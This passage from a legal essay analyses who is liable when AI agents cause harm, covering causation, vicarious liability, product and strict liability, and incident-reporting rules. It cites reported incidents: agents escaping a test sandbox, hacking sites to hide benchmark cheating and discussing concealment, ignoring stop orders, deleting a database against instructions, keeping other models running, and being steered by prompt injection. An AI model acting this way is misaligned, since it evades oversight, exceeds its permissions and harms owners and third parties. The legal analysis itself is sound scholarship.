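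The law has good reason not to treat an AI agent's choice as breaking the chain of causation. When a person freely decides to do harm, the victim can sue that person instead of those who acted earlier. An AI agent has no legal personality, so if its choice relieved everyone who acted earlier of liability, the victim would have nobody to sue.

Even a human's decision does not always break the chain of causation. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht*, seven young offenders escaped from an island at night while the three officers meant to guard them were in bed, and damaged a yacht. In 1970 the House of Lords held that the government could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because the officers were there to prevent this kind of harm. A sandbox has a similar purpose, so a developer that carelessly leaves one open can hardly escape liability by arguing that the agent chose to leave.

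Unpredictability still matters, mainly in deciding whether a particular defendant was careless. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. An ordinary user might have had no reason to expect that and would then owe nothing. A developer has less of an excuse because, as Herbosch observes in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), wider use of imperfect AI inevitably brings some harm.

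### Using the agent's behaviour as evidence about people

*Operational Agency* proposes weighing the parties' contributions without treating the agent as a person. A court would examine how strongly the agent pursued a goal (in place of intent), how well it could predict results (in place of foresight), and what safety features it had (as evidence of the standard of care). The court would then draw a graph linking these characteristics to the choices of developers, deployers and users.

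In the paper's example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful, and nobody can sue the agents. The proposed method would focus on whoever enabled CreatorBot to launch other agents and decided what checks to put on them.

In Shambaugh's case, the agent's safety features would be the most useful evidence. The agent could publish a post about a named person without anyone reading it first, and its owner said the point was to see whether it could work without human intervention. These facts make a reasonable case that the owner was careless.

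The agent's pursuit of its goal is much weaker evidence of anyone's intent. Its attack on the person who had rejected its code looks purposeful, but the purpose could have come from the owner's instructions, OpenClaw's default soul document, the model's training or the agent's own edits. A graph could include all four possibilities without showing which was right. Similarly, an agent may be able to predict that a post will hurt someone when its owner doesn't know the post exists.

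The method therefore works best as a checklist of evidence to collect. It can't replace proof of what a person knew, and it depends on the same logs that a claimant may be unable to get.

### A number for each party's responsibility

In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure how close each party's choice came to deciding the outcome. They defined a party's degree of responsibility for a result it helped to cause as:

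1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this party's choice becomes decisive. If a candidate wins 6 to 5, every supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before one supporter's vote could decide the result, so k is 5 and each supporter scores 1/6.

In the example of the two open paths, closing the developer's path would have prevented the harm only if the vendor's path had also been closed. That requires one other change, so the developer scores 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2, and the vendor scores 1/2 for the same reason. Adding the monitor would have prevented the harm without any other change, so the deployer scores 1. The last column of the table uses invented figures to show how a jury might divide the fault.

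| Party | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility | Possible jury share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 1/2 | 50% |
| Vendor | 1 | 1/2 | 20% |
| Deployer | 0 | 1 | 30% |

The score leaves out how careful each party was, so it does not measure blame. If a second vendor had left a third path open, the developer's score would drop to 1/3 even though the developer had behaved no better. The deployer scores 1 even if it had good reason to believe both paths were closed.

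Chockler and Halpern account for what each party knew with a separate "degree of blame", which averages the score over the situations that party considered possible. Suppose the deployer thought there was a 10% chance that any path was open. Its degree of blame is 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. A developer that knew about both paths and knew there was no monitor has a degree of blame of 1/2, five times as much. That seems closer to an ordinary moral judgement, but the calculation still leaves out whose job it was to close the paths or watch the agents.

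The scores also can't be used as shares of damages, because they add up to 2 and the three companies would together pay twice the loss. Dividing each score by the total would make the payments add up to the loss, but the deployer would then owe half of it simply because its omission was decisive.

American juries usually assign percentages of fault that add up to 100. They consider how badly each party behaved and how closely its conduct was connected to the harm. A jury might give the developer the largest share because the developer knew about both paths, even though the deployer alone could have stopped the attack.

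If the loss is $1 million, those shares come to $500,000 for the developer, $200,000 for the vendor and $300,000 for the deployer. If the vendor is bankrupt, joint and several liability lets the victim recover the full $1 million from either the developer or the deployer, which can then seek a contribution from the other. Under several liability, each party owes only its share, so the victim loses $200,000. California generally applies joint liability to financial losses and several liability to harms such as distress. English courts let victims recover in full from any party liable for the same damage, and then divide the cost among the parties as seems "just and equitable".

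### Who holds the evidence

The companies a victim might sue hold much of the evidence. Von Arx and colleagues could read what the agents wrote on the wiki, but only OpenAI had the agents' chains of thought. In the United States, both sides must preserve relevant records once they can reasonably expect a claim, and must hand them over in a lawsuit. Europe's new product-liability rules also ease the burden of proof for some victims.

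Evidence can disappear before anyone realises it matters. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reported that rebuilding a server in early July wiped the message board that OpenAI's agents had used in May. Rebuilding a compromised server is sensible, but saving a copy first would have made it easier to reconstruct the earlier events.

An outside investigation cannot replace a court's powers if the company sets the investigation's terms. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that investigators' access to OpenAI was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion", and that they would want to keep a good relationship with the company. A lawsuit could avoid that problem, but it costs money. Hugging Face decided not to sue, citing a lack of resources, and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to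 *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

Victims can't ask for records of an incident they don't know about. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on reporting "critical safety incidents", but all three set very high thresholds. *Media Monitor* lists only incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. California's law also covers a loss of control that causes any death or bodily injury, but that would not include a purely digital break-in.

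The wiki agents injured nobody, and the known damage was mainly hours spent cleaning up. They discussed ways to hide their behaviour, but it would be difficult to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The RubyGems attack was more serious but probably also fell below the thresholds. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty under these laws to report either incident.

One argument for high reporting thresholds is that a developer that tests agents constantly may see hundreds of minor failures, and officials could miss an important report among them. Broader reporting could also strengthen developers' existing incentive to avoid testing. But a regulator that hears only about disasters can't learn from the failures that precede them. *Media Monitor* notes that California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required broader reporting, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

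The European Union's duty to report serious incidents reaches somewhat further. Nolan gives the deadline as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report about the wiki but would not say when. These reports go to the authorities, not the public. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* found that the wiki episode did not fit neatly into any reporting category.

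Outsiders therefore uncovered much of what happened. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it secret. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. On September 6, SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) that the company had acknowledged not disclosing the episode and had promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Three days later, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, described further sites that independent researchers had found.

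Helmut Leitner, who hosts DSEWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. A duty to notify the owners of outside systems whenever an agent enters or changes them without permission would have covered his case, however small the damage. It would also give victims a chance to save their own records before they are lost.

A duty to notify victims would work only if developers could find the incidents. OpenAI apparently did not tell RubyGems about the attack. Willison suggested that the company either still could not find the attack in its logs or had found it and decided to say nothing. The duty would address deliberate silence, but developers would also need to keep logs that they could search months later.

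## Answering for an agent as an employer answers for an employee

A victim may identify the company behind an agent, obtain the logs and find that the company took every reasonable precaution, in which case a negligence claim would fail. But if a human employee had carelessly done the same damage at work, the company would normally be vicariously liable, meaning it would have to pay however careful it had been itself.

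Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a widely cited summary of American law, employers are liable for torts (wrongs a victim can sue over) that employees commit "while acting within the scope of their employment", as quoted in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*. If a driver runs a red light while making a delivery and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the driver's employer even if the driver was very well trained and had a perfect record.

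The same rule would help victims of AI agents. In the hotel example, the missing off switch didn't cause the cancellations the agent made before the manager noticed. If a clerk had carelessly cancelled those bookings, the firm would have been responsible for every one, assuming the hotels could recover that kind of loss.

### Why employers pay, and whether the reasons carry over

One reason for the rule is that employers choose their staff, tell them how to work and can dismiss them, so liability encourages employers to use those powers carefully. A deployer has similar powers over an agent because it picks the product, writes the instructions and sets the permissions, but usually only the developer can retrain the model.

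In a 1946 English case about divided control, a harbour board had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm that loaded ships. The firm told the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane, and when he injured someone, the House of Lords held the board liable. By that reasoning, the developer might often count as an agent's employer, because training does so much to determine how the agent works. English courts can now hold two employers liable for the same employee's act, which would suit agents better than having to choose one.

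Another reason, which Dalley gives in *A Theory of Agency Law*, is that whoever gains from acting through someone else should also bear the costs. This applies fully to AI agents. If a company could escape liability for a clerk's mistakes by replacing the clerk with an AI agent, it would have a reason to make the switch even if the agent made more mistakes.

Employers can also usually pay more than their employees, and an agent can't pay anything. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter supporting California's new statute, pointed out that AI has no liability insurance or bank account. But some deployers also have little money. The Australian whose agent allegedly hacked a fitness studio's booking system stood to gain one place in a class and had little control over how the agent tried to get it. The case for vicarious liability is much stronger against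 a company that runs agents as part of its business than against a user like this.

### A rule that needs a legal person

Vicarious liability makes one person pay for a wrong that another has committed. Only a legal person, meaning a human being, a company or another body that can have rights and duties, can commit such a wrong. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* explains that the common law therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, like a typewriter or a fax machine. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, was writing in about 2006, when programs were far simpler. But her argument depends on a program's legal status, so better AI doesn't undermine it.

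A court could still apply the rule by analogy, making the deployer pay if a human employee who did what the agent did would have committed a tort. The victim would not have to show that the deployer's precautions were flawed. But the comparison is awkward when an agent makes a mistake no human would make. Agency law also generally treats what an employee learns on the job as known to the employer. If courts borrowed that rule too, OpenAI would have "known" that its agents were inside Hugging Face. Most judges would probably leave such a large change to the legislature.

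Alternatively, a court could skip vicarious liability and treat the agent's act as the deployer's own, in one of two ways. It could treat the agent as a tool. Someone whose tool malfunctions is generally liable only for carelessness in choosing, maintaining or using it, so the victim may again have to prove negligence. Or the court could judge the act as if the deployer had done it by hand. The insurer in the earlier example would then be treated as having sent a customer's medical details to a stranger itself, which is plainly careless. A deployer that had taken every precaution would win under the first approach but probably lose under the second.

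English law seems likely to keep to established rules. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published its final, non-binding statement on liability for harm caused by AI. According to the law firm Freshfields, it concluded that AI systems have no legal personality and that existing law can generally deal with such harm. Commenting on the draft, Pinsent Masons, another law firm, noted that an employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

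According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final version also covers in more detail non-delegable duties, which an organisation still owes after handing the work to someone else. In 2013, for example, the UK Supreme Court held that a school could owe such a duty to a pupil injured in a swimming lesson run by outside contractors. A school that used an AI agent for similar work might still owe the duty, though a court would have to decide what counts as a lack of care by an agent.

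### Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's software

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated a chatbot's mistake as the airline's own. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot said that Moffatt could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the chatbot linked to a page that ruled out such claims after travel. The airline refused a refund, and the tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

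Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Taken literally, the argument would also have freed the airline from liability for what its human staff said.

The tribunal held that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so it did not need to rely on vicarious liability. It reached this conclusion without knowing how the chatbot had been built or tested, because the airline had provided no information about it. In practice, the chatbot's wrong answer was much of the evidence that the airline had been careless.

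Other courts do not have to follow the decision, and Air Canada argued its case poorly, relying on contract terms that it never produced. The tribunal also described the chatbot as just a part of the airline's website, a description that would poorly fit an agent that breaks into another company's computers.

*Mobley v. Workday*, an American case, concerns software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied without success for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Federal discrimination law covers an employer and "any agent" of the employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated the task of rejecting applicants to Workday. She did not accept that Workday was an "employment agency", according to Akin's *Court Allows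 Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

The "agent" in this case is Workday, a company and therefore a legal person, so Judge Lin did not have to decide whether software can be an agent. The case is also about Workday's own liability as the supplier, not an employer's liability for the software. But Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* highlights Lin's observation that the discrimination statutes do not distinguish between delegating work to an automated agent and to a live human one. Victims of AI agents could use the same reasoning under other laws.

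Chang also answers the objection that employers don't control software whose workings they can't see. Agency law requires only a right of control, even if the employer seldom uses it, and Workday's customers can override a decision, switch off features or end the contract. Most deployers of AI agents have similar rights. If an agent ignores stop orders, however, a deployer may be unable to exercise its right of control in time.

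In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Workday said it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. HR Dive reported that in January 2026 the company argued that the age discrimination statute did not protect job applicants from screening that unintentionally disadvantages older people. The judge rejected the argument, and on March 27 Workday asked for permission to appeal before trial. None of these rulings decided whether the software had discriminated.

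### An agent "on a frolic of its own"

An employer answers only for wrongs within the scope of the employee's work. The UK Supreme Court considered this limit in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, resented a disciplinary warning and set out to harm the company. In November 2013 Morrisons gave him its payroll data to pass to its outside auditors. He did so, but kept a copy and later posted it online. 5RB's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondents)* (2020), a summary by a barristers' chambers, puts the number of people exposed at 99,998. Skelton went to prison, and more than 9,000 current and former employees sued Morrisons.

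Two lower courts held Morrisons vicariously liable, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It asked whether the leak was so closely connected with Skelton's authorised work that it could fairly be regarded as part of his job. His job gave him the opportunity, but that was not enough to make Morrisons liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. As 5RB explains, the court distinguished an employee who is furthering the employer's business, "however misguidedly", from one on a "frolic of his own". Dobson's *Vicarious liability* traces the "frolic" phrase to an 1834 case, *Joel v Morison*.

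By this test, Claude Mythos 5 acted within the scope of its work when it published the malicious package, because the package was meant to get it into the fictional company it had been told to attack. A human tester who did the same would have done the job very badly but still acted within its scope.

An employee who breaks an instruction can also be acting within the scope of the job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver obstructed a rival's bus although his employer had forbidden it, and the company was still liable. By the same reasoning, PocketOS's agent was within the scope of its work when it deleted the database, despite its instructions against destructive commands.

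Like Skelton, the insurer's agent disclosed confidential data, but handling correspondence was its job and it had no grudge. A clerk who is deceived by a caller is still working for the employer, so vicarious liability would fit this leak better than it fitted the one at Morrisons. The comparison with a clerk is less exact for prompt injection, because a clerk who follows a forged order believes it came from the employer, whereas it may be impossible to show whom an agent "believed" it was serving.

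Summer Yue's agent kept clearing out her inbox after she told it to stop. *Limpus* seems a better comparison than dismissal, because the agent was still doing the work it had started, on her computer and with her permissions. A deployer might still argue that a stop order ends an agent's authority, as dismissal ends an employee's. The models that reportedly acted to keep other models running were closer to being on a frolic, since nobody had given them that goal.

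Even then, a frolic is a poor description of an agent's conduct. An employee has a life and interests outside work, whereas an agent runs only because someone started it. A court looking for an agent's private motive might also find several explanations. For instance, MJ Rathbun's post about Scott Shambaugh could have been spite or a misguided attempt to get its code accepted.

A stronger reason not to give deployers this defence is that an agent's victims can't sue the agent, whereas Morrisons' employees could at least sue Skelton. The same reason applies to the chain of causation. The defence would also help deployers most when their agents were furthest out of control. DeMott, too, rejects the comparison between a malfunctioning program and an employee on a frolic. If courts extend vicarious liability to agents, they should leave this exception out, or perhaps keep it only for cases in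 which an outsider has taken over the agent. Deployers would then answer for more than employers do, which might be too harsh on a private user.

### California's ban on blaming the AI's autonomy

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers the company that trained a model, the one that built an agent on it, the deployer and the individual user. A host such as Railway, which only received an agent's command, arguably did not develop, modify or use the AI, so it could still make that argument.

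Defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can show that another "person or entity" was at fault. That wording probably prevents a jury from assigning part of the fault to the agent, so the people and companies involved would have to share all the fault. The legislature spelled out the remaining defences in September 2025. Business groups had worried that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025).

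The section removes an excuse but doesn't create a right to sue. Claimants must still establish "all the elements of their causes of action", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). If the fitness studio sued in California, the user could not argue that the agent had acted by itself, but could still argue that the hacking was unforeseeable. LASST, whose suit against OpenAI cites the section, also has to prove its case.

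Defendants cannot use the agent's own decision to act as a defence, but they may be able to use the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. In May, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quoted another committee's view that the bill would prevent defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The September amendment expressly allowed evidence about foreseeability, so courts should give the earlier comment little weight.

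The Assembly committee also asked whether owners of "rogue AI" would claim that it had acted outside the scope of its duties. If a California court applied vicarious liability by analogy, section 1714.46 would probably block that claim, because it amounts to saying that the agent acted by itself. A deployer could reply that the claimant has to prove scope, so denying it is not a defence. But under the section, the defendant also "may not assert" the agent's autonomy, and that wording seems wide enough to cover a denial.

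### Making the AI system a legal person

A more radical proposal is to make the AI system a legal person, so that victims could sue it. Alexander and colleagues distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates to organise people's rights and liabilities, from human beings, whom the law recognises as persons because of what they are. An AI system with a company's status could own money, make contracts and pay damages. One with a human being's status would have basic rights, including freedom from slavery, so it is hard to see how a business could own it.

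A legislature could also grant only some of these powers. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, raises the option of legal personality for AI without recommending it. The Commission noted that legal persons can have "different bundles of rights and obligations", according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. It doubted that any current AI system was advanced enough for legal personality.

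The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", but concluded in 2020 that giving AI systems legal personality was unnecessary. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the 2017 proposal as one of the more radical responses to fully autonomous machines.

According to Legal Futures, the reasons for giving AI agents legal personhood include filling gaps in liability and encouraging innovation by separating developers from liability. That separation worries critics such as Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who argued in 2017 that people could use electronic persons to shield themselves from the consequences of their own conduct. Suppose a developer made each agent a separate legal person with $10,000, and one of them caused a $2 million loss. The victim would recover $10,000, and the developer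 would owe nothing more.

Bryson and her co-authors pointed to the International Tin Council, an organisation that several governments had set up to support the price of tin. It collapsed in 1985 with enormous debts. Because the council was a separate legal person, the House of Lords held that its creditors could not recover the money from the governments.

Defenders of legal personhood for AI can reply that companies already have limited liability, and that the law could require each AI person to hold enough money to cover the harm it might do. But that money would have to come from the developer or deployer, whom the victim could have sued directly. A company also has directors, whom a court can fine or imprison for their own wrongs, while an AI person might have nobody in that position.

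Legal personality for agents would not necessarily help deployers. If an agent could commit a tort, a court could apply vicarious liability to its deployer directly rather than by analogy. But the deployer could then argue that the agent had been on a frolic of its own, or that its free choice had broken the chain of causation. A legislature could rule out both arguments by making deployers answer for whatever their agents do, and it could do so without making the agent a person.

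## Liability without proof of fault: defective products and dangerous activities

Under strict liability, a person can owe compensation for harm without proof of carelessness or intent, even if they took every care to avoid it. Manufacturers face strict liability when a defective product injures someone, and so do people who blast rock with dynamite or keep a tiger. A victim who can't prove that an AI company was negligent might try to show that one of these rules covers the agent.

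### How a product can be defective

In 1963 California's Supreme Court held a power tool's manufacturer liable for William Greenman's injury without asking whether the company had been careless. A piece of wood had flown out of the tool, a gift from his wife, and struck him on the forehead. The court wanted the companies that sell defective products to bear the cost of the resulting injuries.

The claimant still has to prove a defect. The defect may lie in a product's manufacture, its design or the information that comes with it (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024, *Insuring emerging risks from AI*).

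A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as badly fitted brakes on one car in a thousand. Copies of a program are normally identical, so software rarely has this kind of defect. Even if PocketOS's agent malfunctioned, a court would probably treat a tendency that every copy shares as part of the design.

Claimants in many American courts must prove a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. If a coding agent deletes files unprompted, the obvious alternative is a version that waits for approval. The court would weigh the harm this version would have prevented against its cost and the time users would lose to interruptions. That is close to Judge Hand's test for negligence, so strict liability for design defects is less strict than its name suggests.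 The main difference is that the court judges the product rather than the developer's conduct, so a developer gains little by showing that its engineers were careful.

Claimants will usually find it easier to propose a change to the software around the model, such as a cap on deletions, than to the model itself. A cap is simple to describe and its cost is easy to estimate, whereas it is hard to show what a differently trained model would have done. Claimants can also use a rival product as evidence that a safer design was feasible. In the *ShutdownMod* tests, some models ignored stop orders far more often than others, so a customer harmed by one of the worst could point to a model that complied more often.

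California also lets claimants argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, who blame ChatGPT for their son's suicide, make this argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The argument would suit a case where an agent ignores the word "stop", but it would be less useful in a case like PocketOS, because ordinary consumers have no settled expectations about how an agent should handle a credential mismatch.

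A missing warning can make a well-designed product defective. In the hotel example, the developer had published the 4% failure rate, but the hotels might argue that the rate belonged in the setup instructions, where the booking firm would have seen it before connecting the agent.

The hotels' claim would probably still fail. As in negligence, claimants generally can't recover lost income alone, nor can they recover for damage to the product itself. Courts leave business customers to seek compensation for such losses under their contracts.

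### Whether AI counts as a product

Courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. One reason is that software often delivers information. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and needed liver transplants after eating what they picked. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one.

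Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies tested that distinction. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after using the company's app, which lets people talk to fictional characters. In its May 21 order, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) took her allegations as true, as it had to at that stage, and let most of the case proceed. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the court held that the app is a product so long as the defect arises from its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) connects this reasoning to earlier rulings on social media platforms, in which courts also looked at how particular features worked.

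Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, had warned that early victories like this one might give claimants false hope.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated several suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (California Superior Court, 2026). According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), there were twelve suits, and they allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide. A newer complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), claims strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, with negligence as an alternative.

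The results so far are mixed. On April 13 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a murder-suicide, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported. But the dispute was about a parallel case in state court, not whether ChatGPT is a product. In March a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. The court there was unwilling to extend product liability to the platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

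An agent may be easier to call a product than a chatbot is, because it takes actions. A command that wipes a database is not an idea or an opinion, so the agent's maker can't easily compare itself to the publisher of the mushroom book. The maker could still argue that it sells a service, since customers usually pay for access to a system that runs on the maker's computers.

Garcia also sued Google, whose models the app allegedly used. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge's finding that Google's alleged involvement supported the theory that it "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app. Google denied designing or managing the app. The liability of a developer in Anthropic's position at PocketOS, whose model runs inside another company's agent, could therefore depend on how much it helped with the integration. Selling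 access to a model probably wouldn't count as substantial participation, but working with the customer on when the agent asks for approval might.

Congress could settle some of these questions. The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would require proof of a reasonable alternative design unless the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable". *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes a proposal with the same exception. That proposal would also cover financial harm, which would remove the hotels' biggest obstacle, and would treat deployers who substantially modify a product as developers.

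### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Software counts as a product, including software used over the internet, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of business.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its cybersecurity and any ability to keep learning after release. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* argues that such learning complicates the idea of a fixed design, since a chatbot safe at launch may become harmful later. The directive deals with much of this problem by keeping manufacturers responsible for defects that arise while the product is under their control, for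 example through an update.

Victims can claim compensation for injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, except property used only for work. They can also claim for the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally.

Suppose a retired teacher in Lyon buys a coding agent in 2027. The agent reads a web page containing planted instructions and installs a program that destroys the teacher's family photographs. If the teacher presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. If the developer complies but technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the damage, the teacher only has to show that the defect or link is likely for the court to presume it.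 The developer can then try to rebut the presumption.

The developer can't reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker, although a court may reduce the award if the teacher had carelessly turned off the approval step. The developer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but published prompt injections make that hard to believe. The award might be modest because it covers the cost of recovering the files. National law decides whether it also covers their sentimental value.

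Summer Yue would find it harder to claim for her deleted emails, even if she lived in Europe and the agent were new. OpenClaw is open-source, so her claim might depend on whether someone had supplied it commercially. She also couldn't claim for any emails she used for work.

Hugging Face could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can. The directive also doesn't cover damage to professional property, such as the company's servers and code. OpenAI could argue that it had never placed its internal research model on the market. A developer that runs such a model in Europe has a slightly weaker argument, since "putting into service" includes the first commercial use of a product in the EU even if nobody has bought it.

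LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists the leak of 53 ChatGPT images alongside the Hugging Face break-in. The people whose images leaked are at least individuals, but a leak neither destroys nor corrupts data. Data-protection law would suit them better unless the leak caused a recognised psychological injury.

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped companies as well. The Commission proposed it in 2022. In claims based on fault, it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, so companies must rely on each country's ordinary rules on fault.

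The product directive also depends on national laws, which member states must pass by December 9, 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a government fails to implement the directive, a victim can't sue a private company directly under it, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Late implementation could therefore leave two people with the same agent and the same loss in different legal positions, depending on where they live.

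### Dynamite, cyber tests and office assistants

Product liability applies only when someone has supplied a product. American law also imposes strict liability on anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous activity", and this rule would suit a test inside a laboratory better. To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, courts often use six factors from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, another influential summary of American law. No single factor has to be decisive.

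| Factor | Test of a frontier model's hacking ability | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of risk | High, since the model is trying to break into computers | Low for any one task |
| Size of the likely harm | Possibly many strangers' systems | Usually one customer's files |
| Whether reasonable care can remove the risk | Disputed | Mostly, with narrow permissions and backups |
| How common the activity is | A few organisations do it | Very common |
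| Suitability of the place | Poor on a network with a route to the internet | Ordinary |
| Value compared with danger | High value, high danger | High value, modest danger |

Using the office assistant does not count as an abnormally dangerous activity, mainly because such assistants are so common. Car crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, yet courts apply negligence to ordinary driving, partly because nearly everyone both creates the risk and benefits from it. Careful deployers can also prevent most of an assistant's mistakes.

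For the cyber test, the dispute would be about whether reasonable care could have removed the danger. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability on a chemical company after a rail car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. Careless maintenance could have caused the leak, so negligence law was enough. Anthropic could argue similarly, because it concluded that a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four of its incidents. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence of a danger that care can't remove, because the agents got out through a flaw nobody knew about. Even so, OpenAI could have run the test on machines with no physical connection to the internet, if that was practical.

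A newer version of the Restatement simplifies the test and requires a highly significant risk of physical harm, which a break-in that copies source code may not create. The claim would be stronger if the agents in a test could reach the computer systems of a hospital or power station.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. That seems right for AI in general but less convincing for a hacking test with safeguards removed. A court could consider AI useful and still treat such a test as a dangerous activity that carries strict liability, as blasting does.

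### What keeping a tiger has to do with it

The owner of a wild animal is usually strictly liable for the physical harm it does. The owner of a domestic animal, such as a dog, is traditionally strictly liable only if the owner knew or had reason to know that the animal had an unusually dangerous tendency, and that tendency caused the harm. Many American states have statutes that extend strict liability for dog bites beyond this rule.

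Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti gave Tucker the analogy of a tiger whose owner "didn't put a lock on the cage". Nelson was describing carelessness, but the owner would usually be legally liable for the harm the tiger caused even if it had broken an excellent lock.

A court would have to extend these rules to cover software, but the dog rule is a plausible middle way between negligence and strict liability for every agent. A developer would be liable without proof of carelessness only for dangers it had reason to know about. The warnings OpenAI had received by early July might well meet that condition.

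It is hard to decide what counts as unusual. OpenAI says every major lab has faced problems like this, so it might argue that its model was no more dangerous than others of its kind. That argument fails for tigers because the whole species is dangerous. Claimants would want courts to treat persistent models with hacking skills like tigers, while developers would want them treated like dogs.

### Weil's case for strict liability

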